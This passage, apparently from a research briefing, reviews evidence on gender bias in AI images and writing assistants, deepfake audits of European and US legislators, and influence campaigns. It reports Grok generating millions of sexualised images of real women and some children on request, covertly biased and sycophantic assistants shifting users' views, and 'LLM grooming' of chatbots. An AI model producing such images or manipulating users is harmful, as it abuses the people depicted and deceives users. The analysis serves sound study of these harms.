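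If one group in an experiment sees skewed pictures and the other sees none, the result mixes the effect of the skew with the effect of seeing any pictures. Isolating the effect of the skew requires showing both groups the same kind of picture with different shares of women.

### Images and search results

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, isolated the skew by randomly assigning one of two gender ratios to the image results for each of four jobs. They showed these results to 130 Americans and chose jobs that few people know, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For some jobs, 90% of the people in the images were men, and for the others half were women. Both ratios came from real Google searches for the word "person" in different countries.

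Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They picked a woman 58% of the time after seeing balanced images and 31% of the time after seeing male-dominated ones. When they had to hire either a man or a woman, they were also less likely to choose the woman after seeing male-dominated images.

This 27-point gap arose because participants already assumed the workers were men, and the balanced images removed that assumption while the male-dominated images left it roughly unchanged. In a follow-up with 137 people, male-dominated images did strengthen the assumption, and images in which 70% of the people were women had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The effects are probably smaller for jobs such as nurse or surgeon, which people already know a lot about.

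In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues used more familiar occupations and a sample chosen to represent the US population. The 423 participants each made 22 Google searches in March 2022. One group searched for images of occupations, another for descriptions of occupations in Google News, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

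The main outcome was the rating's distance from zero, so a stronger association with either gender counted as more bias. On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. If the scale stood for the share of women in a job, the difference would be about three percentage points. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

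Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but its immediate score was not significantly higher than the text group's. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability, so the evidence of a lasting effect comes from the weaker of the two measures.

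A photograph of a doctor usually shows a man or a woman, while a sentence about a doctor doesn't have to mention gender. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people form stronger gender associations from pictures than from text. It can't show how much less bias a balanced set of pictures would have produced. The pictures were also ordinary search results, and the experiment took place a few months before the release of Stable Diffusion.

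*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a later experiment that tested beliefs about age. Among the 459 people who finished it, those who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated its workers' age at 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. This difference does not isolate the effect of the images, because participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of the workers as young might have been more likely to pick a young woman.

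The control group allows a better estimate. Its members searched for unrelated images and guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger in occupations they considered female. The age gap was 0.84 years wider in the image group. This estimate is still rough, because it compares the gender in an uploaded picture with a belief about who does the job.

### Pictures from an image generator

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested how AI-generated pictures affect people's judgements. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44% of these jobs.

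In the experiment, 100 participants repeatedly looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a comparison group saw abstract patterns. Afterwards, both groups made the same kind of choice again.

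White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the group that saw AI pictures. In the comparison group, which saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Women's share, calculated by adding up the published percentages, fell from about 46% to 42% in the AI-picture group and rose from about 51% to 52% in the comparison group.

This is good evidence that a popular image generator's output can change judgements, and a slightly different version of the experiment gave similar results. But the gender effect is hard to separate from the racial one, since participants also chose Black men less often after seeing the pictures. The pictures showed only one occupation. Participants made their second set of choices straight after seeing them, so Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts.

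### Writing with a biased assistant

People also see AI output when they write with an AI assistant. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students at Brac University in Bangladesh to write a career plan for a fictional student. Each participant received one of four biographies, each with a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Participants worked without AI, with a neutral assistant, or with an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to suggest stereotypically male careers for men and stereotypically female ones for women.

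The researchers counted a career as stereotyped if more than 60% of its US workers shared the fictional student's gender. They also used a program to find "agentic" sentences, which describe independence, goals or achievement.

| Help with the plan | Plans with a stereotyped career | Agentic sentences, plans for men | Agentic sentences, plans for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 75% | 63% |
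| Neutral assistant | 39% | 68% | 64% |
| Biased assistant | 71% | 72% | 48% |

The biased assistant made the language of plans for women much less agentic but had no significant effect on the language of plans for men. None of the 42 participants who used it reported noticing anything unusual. On average, they rated the AI's influence on their career recommendations slightly lower than the users of the neutral assistant did.

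The effect is large, but it came from a bias that the researchers wrote into the assistant's instructions. That is closer to the engineered bias described in Bentzen's May talk than to the bias a model picks up from its training data. Using the neutral assistant led to no more stereotyping than writing without AI, but it was instructed to avoid stereotypes, so it may not behave like an everyday chatbot either. The experiment also measured what participants wrote, not what they believed. Some may have accepted a suggestion just to finish the task, without changing their minds.

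Weaker suggestions have had less effect. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) analysed short stories by 414 people, most of whom wrote with next-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Stereotyped suggestions, such as "he" for a president, did not significantly increase the number of stereotyped characters compared with writing without suggestions.

This null result may partly reflect how stereotyped the stories already were. Without any suggestions, participants wrote almost 15 male presidents for every female one, which left little room for an increase. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

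Suggestions that went against the stereotype had more influence. They cut the ratio of male to female doctors from 6.3 to 1.2, and the ratio for presidents to 2.4. But stereotyped characters still outnumbered the others in every scenario, partly because participants rejected counter-stereotypical suggestions more often. Removing an assistant's bias would therefore not remove bias from what people write with its help.

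The biased assistant in Bangladesh may have had a stronger effect because it could supply whole passages. In an earlier experiment, which Hossain and colleagues discuss, Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues found no transfer of gender bias to students who wrote peer reviews in German with AI help, but the assistant had no measurable gender bias to pass on.

*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) describes an experiment with automated counter-stereotypes, which are messages meant to weaken stereotypes. Younger participants showed almost no explicit bias in the control group or after seeing stereotypes, but showed more after seeing either of two kinds of counter-stereotype. The researchers suspect that obvious stereotypes strike people as unfair and lead them to suppress their own bias. If so, people may be on guard against open sexism in AI output but not against career advice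 that differs subtly by gender.

### The feedback loop

A model trained on skewed data can produce skewed output. If that output makes people more biased, and their words and choices then become training data, the bias could grow with each new model. Researchers have tested some of the links in this loop, though not all of them with gender.

The evidence linking an unequal society to skewed output is correlational. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, and later repeated the search in 52. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with greater gender inequality. The pattern held after they adjusted for the share of women in each population, but countries differ in many other ways that could affect search results.

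Glickman and Sharot tested three stages in a row, using faces and emotions:

1. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people did the task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Their own initial answers went from about 50% "more sad" before they met the classifier to 61% in the last round.

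Other participants went through the same steps with people in place of the classifier, and their bias did not grow. When participants saw the classifier's answers but thought they came from a person, the figure reached only 55%.

The classifier amplified the bias because human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. This is the same shortcut as guessing "woman" for every unclear kitchen photograph. Amplification therefore depends on how much reliable information a model has, so an imbalance in the data will not always grow.

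The loop can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Another algorithm overestimated the share by 25 points on average, and people who worked with it overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 before. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them about equally.

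Glickman and Sharot did not test the last step of the loop, which would have required training a second model on the answers of people whom the first had biased. Their experiment with financial managers did involve gender, but tested only how AI output affected human judgement.

The Gender Equity Policy Institute nevertheless lists this feedback among four mechanisms that recur wherever AI makes decisions about people, but its summary presents no experiment supporting it. The idea is plausible, since Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online. But the next model's bias also depends on how much of that material its developers use, whether they rebalance it, and how they adjust the model afterwards. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures rose in one version and fell in the next, so bias does not always grow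 with each release. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one partly on the output of an earlier biased model, and compare them.

Users' preferences could also sustain the loop. Baumler and Daumé describe experiments in which people preferred gender-biased recommendations for careers and college majors to debiased ones. In one of these experiments, the preference was stronger among women. A system that learns from users' choices could relearn stereotypes that its developers had removed.

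### Persuasion and manipulation

In October, Bentzen also linked AI to the manipulation of people's behaviour. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a covert kind of influence in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of those who had used the assistant were closer to the side it favoured. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

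Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to a news digest, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The shift appeared even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

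These results are strong evidence that AI can change opinions without people noticing, but weaker evidence that it can manipulate behaviour, because the outcome measured was an attitude in a survey rather than a vote or another action. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. None of these is about gender, so the shift in opinion doesn't measure how well gendered messages persuade.

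Other recent experiments come closer to measuring behaviour. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased chatbots changed participants' opinions and how they divided up resources. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 on chatbots that flatter their users. Flattering answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person and more trusting of the AI. Such flattery can influence people even if nobody is trying to manipulate them, so it doesn't fit neatly under Bentzen's heading of malign creativity. These experiments were not about gender either.

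The image experiments suggest that women and men respond similarly. Searching for images had a similar effect on both, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Guilbeault works. Vlasceanu and Amodio also found that a participant's gender made no difference to how male-dominated or balanced images changed their view of who does a job. The Bangladeshi experiment had only 34 women, too few for a useful comparison. These results don't support the idea that women are easier to influence. If biased AI output harms women more, it is probably because people of both genders apply the biases they absorb to women.

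### Voters and potential candidates

Sexualised deepfakes and false stories about women politicians are a different problem from skewed pictures of occupations. The experiments on images and writing don't show whether such attacks reduce a candidate's vote or deter other women from standing.

To measure the effect on voters, researchers could show randomly chosen people a fabricated scandal about a woman candidate, the same scandal about a man, or an ordinary profile of either. The version with a man is needed because a scandal might damage any candidate. If support fell by eight points for both, the attack would have worked, but without a gendered effect. If it fell by eight points for the woman and three for the man, the gendered effect would be five points. Support might also rise if voters recognised the attack as fake and rallied behind its target.

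An experiment on deterrence would need people who might realistically run for office. Some would read about a candidate targeted with a sexual deepfake and others about an ordinary campaign, and the women and men in both groups would rate how willing they were to run. This could separate the effect of the attack from other reasons for staying out of politics, such as family or money, which is hard to do with women's own accounts of why they withdrew. But the experiment would probably understate the harm, because reading about an attack on a stranger is much less frightening than being attacked.

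## Counts of sexualised deepfakes and of what image tools produce

Bentzen writes in the European Parliamentary Research Service summary that AI makes it easier to produce non-consensual intimate images (NCII) and that the harm falls mainly on women and children. Counts of such images support this well for women. When researchers searched abusive websites for the names of legislators in the US and Europe, more than 90% of the people they found were women, although most legislators are men. The headline totals are less reliable than the gender gap, because some include search results that don't lead to an image and others include swimwear pictures that may not be abusive.

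### One in six women MEPs

The Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published its audit of the European Parliament in October 2026. Between 26 and 30 September, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women in public life. They linked 50 MEPs (46 women and four men) to deepfake pornography.

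The researchers sorted the results into five categories. An MEP can appear in more than one, so the numbers add up to 104.

| Result | What it means | MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Live image | A manipulated sexual image of the MEP was online | 8 |
| Gateway page | A page about the MEP, with a biography or portrait, linked to a tool that makes such images | 22 |
| Active page or request | The MEP had a named page, or somebody had posted source photographs or asked for a deepfake | 11 |
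| Leftover record | Google still listed a result, but the content could not be found | 37 |
| Seized site | Google still listed a result from a site that the authorities had shut down | 26 |

The researchers found manipulated images online of only eight MEPs, all of them women. A gateway page makes it easy to create such an image, but it isn't evidence that anyone has produced one.

The leftover records are the hardest to interpret. Google may still list a page after its owner has deleted an image from it, or the page may never have had one, because some site owners add a politician's name just to attract people who search for it. Shultz and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They are more confident about the seized sites, since they know where those results came from and what kind of content the sites used to host.

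Based on the published totals, between nine and 28 of the 50 MEPs are in the count only because of old search results, either a leftover record or a result from a seized site. The other MEPs fall into the first three categories, which contain at least 22 different people (if everyone in the two smaller groups also has a gateway page) and at most 41 (if nobody appears twice).

Turning the counts into rates requires the number of women in the Parliament. After the 2024 elections women held 38.5% of the seats, according to Eunews (2026), which is about 277 women and 443 men. The rates are then:

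- women linked to deepfake pornography: 46 / 277 = 16.6%, or one in six
- men linked to deepfake pornography: 4 / 443 = 0.9%, or one in 111
- women with a live image: 8 / 277 = 2.9%, or one in 35

The number of women MEPs changes slightly when members leave and others replace them, but a few seats would barely affect these results.

Some press coverage did not distinguish between the first and last of these rates. ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that all 50 MEPs had appeared in fake pornographic images. Shultz and colleagues used a much broader description, writing that the MEPs were "depicted in or associated with" such material.

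One in 35 is the better figure for how many women MEPs a visitor to those sites could have seen in a sexual deepfake that week. It is a minimum, because some of the old search results probably did lead to deepfakes. One in six is the share of women MEPs whose names have been linked to this trade in some way. That figure is also useful, but it doesn't measure how many women MEPs have a deepfake online.

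### National parliaments and the US Congress

Benjamin Shultz, first author on the MEP audit, had used almost the same method on national parliaments in July. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 legislators in the 27 EU countries and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography.

Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, puts the rates at 7.3% of women and 0.2% of men. Those percentages imply that the audit covered about 1,890 women and 3,980 men, which would make women 32% of the sample. This is close to the 33.5% that the Robert Schuman Foundation (2026), a French research centre, counts in the same parliaments.

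The audit's best-known result is that women were 33 times more likely than men to be affected. Strictly speaking, this is a ratio of odds. The odds for a group are the number of people affected divided by the number not affected, so the unadjusted ratio is roughly

(138 / 1,752) ÷ (9 / 3,970) ≈ 35

Shultz's figure of 33 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law. The model also corrects for rare outcomes, which can otherwise make differences look too large. The adjusted figure is very close to the unadjusted one, so these factors explain very little of the gap between women and men.

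| Legislators | Sites searched | Women linked | Men linked | Women's risk compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2024 | 11 | 25 | 1 | 70 times |
| EU national parliaments, July 2026 | 160 | 138 | 9 | 33 times |
| European Parliament, September 2026 | 200 | 46 | 4 | About 18 times |

The figures in the last column differ widely, but they depend on the small number of men the audits found. If the MEP audit had found two men instead of four, the ratio would have been about 37, and with eight men, about 9. The audits are good evidence that the gap is very large, but they don't reliably show that it is larger in one parliament than another.

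The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, carried out the audit of Congress. According to The 19th (2024), it searched for members' full names, abbreviations and nicknames. Younger members were more likely to appear, while party and region made no difference. The Star's *‘Form of violence’: Deepfake porn is being used to target women politicians* (2025) reports more than 35,000 instances of deepfake content for the 26 members, who included nearly one in six of the women in Congress. That averages about 1,350 each, but a few famous members could account for most of the total.

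Shultz is also the American Sunlight Project's lead researcher, so these aren't three independent confirmations. They use the same basic method, and any mistakes in it could affect all three.

The choice of websites may have been a mistake. Both European audits included sites for covert photographs of women in public life, where men were never likely to appear. This must widen the gap somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, because the lists also included general deepfake sites, and eight of the nine men in the national audit appeared only in old search results with no content behind them.

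Another risk is mistaken identity. To check the method, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Only seven produced results, and those matched the names of real adult performers. That rate is about the same as the share of women legislators in the results, so the audit relies on the researcher spotting such coincidences. This is easy if a page has the politician's portrait, but harder if only a search engine listing remains. The coincidence rate for real legislators may well be lower, since a name generator probably produces many common names.

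Shultz concludes from the test that the results reflect targeted activity. The test does show that these sites don't produce a page for every name. But a site that automatically created a page for every well-known woman would give the same result, without anyone singling out a particular legislator. Searching for equally prominent women outside politics would help to settle whether holding office adds to the risk.

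In the two European audits, the share of women MEPs affected was more than twice that of women in national parliaments (16.6% against 7.3%). Part of that difference may come from the 40 extra websites in the MEP audit. Live images allow a slightly better comparison. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that Shultz found fake sexual images or videos directly in 38 of the 147 national cases. At most one of the 38 can be a man, so about 2.0% of the women in national parliaments had a live image, compared with 2.9% of women MEPs. With only eight MEPs involved, that difference could easily be due to chance.

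Shultz notes that fewer than ten of the 38 live images may have come from ordinary photo editing rather than AI. That could be nearly a quarter of them, which matters for Bentzen's claim that AI is "enabling" this abuse.

Among women, ministers and party leaders were much more likely to appear than other legislators. This fits Bentzen's statement that women in visible roles face more sexualised attacks, but the finding is less secure than the gender gap. Shultz's blog post of the same title, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, gives preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, where seniority made little difference. Only gender had a strong effect in both studies. Their results also differ on whether legislators in countries with laws against sexual deepfakes are less exposed.

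### The 98% and 99% figures

Long before these audits, two figures from a 2023 report by the company Security Hero dominated the debate: 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and 99% of the people targeted were women.

Many writers repeat the numbers without naming the company. Döll (2024), in *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women’s role in the EU*, attributes them only to a study from late 2023. Shultz's blog post calls the 98% "one widely cited estimate". UN Women's *AI-powered online abuse* gives them directly after a different estimate, that 90 to 95% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and around 90% show women, and does not explain why the two differ. A reader who sees the figures in all these sources could think that several studies had reached the same result.

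The numbers also change as people copy them. Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?* credits Security Hero but puts the share of women at 94%. That figure may come from a different result in the company's report, that 94% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment.

Security Hero analysed 95,820 videos, along with 85 channels and more than 100 websites connected with deepfakes. The videos can't be a random sample of all deepfake videos, because there is no full list to draw from. If researchers start with sites devoted to deepfakes, and most of those sites are pornographic, pornography will dominate the results. The researchers will also miss deepfakes that circulate elsewhere, such as a politician's fake speech shared in a messaging app.

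A single site can greatly affect such a total. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 of them, showing 3,800 people, according to researchers cited in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). That is equivalent to 45% of Security Hero's collection. The forum closed in 2025.

The claim that deepfake videos increased by 550% between 2019 and 2023 has a similar weakness. It appears to come from comparing Security Hero's total with the 14,678 videos that another company, Deeptrace, counted in 2019, so a wider search could account for some of the increase.

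No newer study seems to have measured what share of all deepfake videos is pornographic. The 98% figure was probably too high even in 2023 as an estimate for the whole internet, and it may be further off now that anyone can make a realistic non-sexual video in minutes. It also covers only videos, not the still images that most "nudifying" tools produce.

The 99% figure is better supported. Women were 96% of the affected members in the audit of Congress, 94% in the national parliaments and 92% in the European Parliament. Shultz also cites July 2026 research by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, on popular image-editing tools in a public library of AI models. AI Forensics estimated that 95% of the attempts to sexualise a picture were aimed at women. It would be safer to say that more than nine in ten victims are women than to repeat the 99% figure.

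Sexual deepfakes target women more than men, but deepfakes as a whole don't necessarily do so, at least among senior American politicians. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans* describes a count of 156 deepfake incidents over two years that targeted serving US officials. President Trump accounted for more than half of them.

### Grok's images on X

Legislators are a tiny share of the people in these images. At the start of 2026, researchers had a rare chance to see what a popular image tool produces for ordinary users, because Grok's account on the social network X publicly posted the pictures that users requested. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X.

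The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Huge numbers of users then asked the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

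Early estimates of the abuse were far lower than later ones. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that the company Copyleaks had seen about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the day of Musk's post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, later estimated an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days. Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual in the part of the stream it observed, while CCDH tried to estimate all sexualised images.

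Three larger analyses followed. The first, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, was published on 5 January 2026 and examined more than 20,000 images. Of these, 53% showed a person in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The New York Times analysed a much larger sample of 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. At that rate, 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

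CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period that began on 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. CCDH multiplied this share by an estimated total of 4.6 million images to get 3,002,712. The last few digits are not meaningful, because the sampling error alone is about 30,000 in either direction.

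The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million are more consistent than they seem. The higher one, from CCDH, includes men and children and covers 11 days instead of nine. According to The Independent, almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is about 43% of everything Grok produced in the period. The AI Forensics percentages also give 43% (0.53 × 0.81), and the New York Times figure is at least 41%. Three teams with different samples therefore found that roughly two in five of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women.

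All three used AI to classify at least some of the pictures, so they could have made similar errors. CCDH's method is also slightly unclear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, but a spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked the tool's decisions.

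The definition of a sexualised image matters more. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual pose, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had agreed. Some of the three million images could show invented characters or users who edited their own photographs, as Musk did.

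In the July audit, Shultz describes CCDH's total as three million "non-consensual deepfakes", but CCDH did not establish that the images fit that description. The number of non-consensual images was probably very large, because many requests were to undress women in real photographs, but nobody has measured it. These totals also do not show how many women were affected, because users could request many versions of the same picture.

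CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of apparent children in its sample, or 0.5%, and estimated a total of 23,338. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. AI Forensics reported that 2% of the images in its sample showed people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes non-sexual pictures and relies on an AI model's guess about age. Its later research on image-editing tools found that 6.7% of attempts to sexualise a picture targeted children.

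These numbers support Bentzen's inclusion of children among the victims, though "primarily" fits women much better. Images of child abuse were a small percentage of the total, but the total was so large that they still numbered in the thousands in under two weeks.

X responded on 8 or 9 January by limiting image creation on the platform largely to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to create pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok. X and xAI did not answer the New York Times' request for comment. Several governments opened investigations.

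Conger and colleagues found that, after the new rules, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X.

The episode is the best evidence so far for Bentzen's use of the word "enabling". Even if all 311,762 images from the previous nine days had been sexualised pictures of women, the later figure of 1.8 million would be almost six times as high. Image-editing software had existed for decades and specialised AI tools for years, but nothing comparable had appeared on a major social network. A free tool inside an app that people already used made the abuse much easier, though Musk's post also drew a lot of attention to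 the tool. Some users may already have been making similar images elsewhere, so the rise on X could overstate the overall rise.

### Private images, audiences and effects

The Grok images were unusually easy to count because they were public. Most tools don't publish what they make. If someone makes a fake nude of a classmate on a phone and sends it to three friends, a search engine won't find it. Indicator reports that even on Grok the public posts were only part of the problem, and that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, found that people had used the separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

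Searching by name also finds only people whose names appear next to their pictures, so it works for politicians and celebrities but is nearly useless for schoolgirls, colleagues or former partners. The audits of legislators can't show what share of all women have been depicted in sexualised deepfakes, or whether politicians are at greater risk than other people.

Public counts could fall while the abuse grows. Shultz writes that much of the activity has become less visible since the authorities shut down several large sites. Eight more sites were seized shortly before the July audit came out, which ended the exposure of 19 of the legislators in the audit. Repeating the search would find fewer people, even if users had moved to tools on their own computers. Open Measures, a research group Shultz cites, found that daily activity on a message board where people commissioned deepfakes nearly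 tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May. This suggests growth, but it was a single board and may have gained users from sites that had closed.

Better estimates would need data that companies hold. In the blog post, Shultz argues that nobody can reasonably estimate the total until platforms and web hosts cooperate. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that the company blocked research on it by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit.

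The audits also don't measure how many people saw an image. A legislator counts as affected whether a deepfake of them had ten views or ten million. View counts would be especially useful for testing Bentzen's argument about democracy, because an image that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to change how voters judge a candidate.

An image can harm a woman even if few people see it, for instance if it reaches her family or employer. But Döll quotes the forensic psychologist Dean Fido as saying that many victims don't know the pictures exist. A woman who doesn't know about an image cannot have left politics because of it, though it might still have damaged her reputation.

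## Case reports of influence campaigns aimed at women

Foreign influence campaigns now often use AI, but the EU's main collection of cases has no figures on how many targets are women. The documented AI attacks on women politicians came from very different sources: a Russia-aligned network in Moldova, a student in Uganda and, in Ireland, someone the police never identified. Most everyday online abuse of women politicians doesn't seem to depend on AI.

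### How investigators trace a campaign

The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports regularly on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). For its fourth report, published in March, it analysed 540 incidents from 2025 (EEAS, 2026). An incident is a deceptive action with a specific aim, such as releasing a fake news video through a network of false accounts.

Investigators rarely have a confession or a leaked order, so they look for repeated behaviour. They record which accounts and websites took part in each incident and which keep appearing together. In a network called Operation Overload, for example, one set of accounts usually posts a video and a second set reshares it. Investigators can name such a cluster and follow it for years without knowing who runs it.

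Identifying who is behind a campaign takes stronger evidence, such as the ownership of a website. About a dozen seemingly independent news sites depended on a domain that a Chinese state-owned company had registered. Shared accounts are weaker evidence. The EEAS found the same network of fake accounts promoting both Overload, a Russian-aligned operation, and Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned one. The accounts were probably for hire, so identifying who ran them would not necessarily reveal the client.

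The EEAS attributes 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It has not attributed the other 65%, which show signs, but not proof, of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks.

The EEAS does not monitor every region or language, and 88% of the posts and other content it recorded came from X, partly because data from X are easier to get. It looks for foreign interference, so its count mostly excludes abuse by a woman's own compatriots.

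### What AI adds

Campaign operators used AI in 147 of the 540 incidents (27%), up from 41 in 2024. They use it to write and rephrase articles, translate them into many languages, generate profile pictures for invented people, and clone voices for videos. People could do most of this before, but it took more time, money or skill.

The 27% figure measures how common AI has become in these campaigns, not how much difference it makes. A cloned voice and an AI-drawn website logo are both uses of AI, but the voice can deceive people in a way the logo can't. The EEAS considers much of the material low-quality and reports that most operations fail to attract real engagement.

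The exception is Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned network whose content gets between 5,000 and 4 million views. The EEAS report is not entirely consistent on this point, since it also cites Storm-1516's AI videos as an example of obvious fakes with little engagement. Perhaps AI is not the main reason for the network's success, because in 2025 the network relied increasingly on paid influencers, who already had audiences.

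Influence campaigns can also target language models by publishing material in bulk, a practice known as LLM grooming. The main suspect is Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, which publishes around 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites. The EEAS says only that the network is "suspected" of grooming, but in the foreword the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, presents LLM grooming as an established practice.

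The evidence that chatbots repeat false stories is stronger than the evidence that anyone planted the stories for them. Bentzen reported in December 2025 that leading chatbots repeated stories linked to Storm-1516 32% of the time in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. One possible reason is that 67% of the sites NewsGuard rates highest block AI companies from using their articles for free, so poor sources make up more of the material available to those companies. But a chatbot can get a false story from either its training data or a live web search, and the 32% figure does not separate the two.

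The false stories in Bentzen's examples are about topics such as aid to Ukraine, not women. To find out whether LLM grooming harms women in particular, researchers could ask chatbots about similar false stories involving women and men in politics, before and after a network publishes them.

### What the FIMI report says about women

EEAS counted about 140 people targeted by the campaigns in 2025, most of them political figures, but gives no breakdown by gender. It names three women (Maia Sandu, Ursula von der Leyen and Kaja Kallas) and three men (Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz) as examples. Because these six were picked as illustrations, they don't show what share of all the targets were women.

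The European Parliament slides for Bentzen's May talk use this report to illustrate AI-enabled manipulation. The report is good evidence for the growing use of AI, but it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that influence campaigns primarily harm women. Testing that claim would require at least comparing women's share of the targets with their share of similarly prominent politicians.

### Moldova: a foreign campaign

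Maia Sandu, Moldova's pro-Western president, is probably the best-known woman targeted by such a campaign. Bentzen describes a 2023 deepfake video in which Sandu seemed to support a pro-Russian party, but does not say who made it or give figures for its reach or effect.

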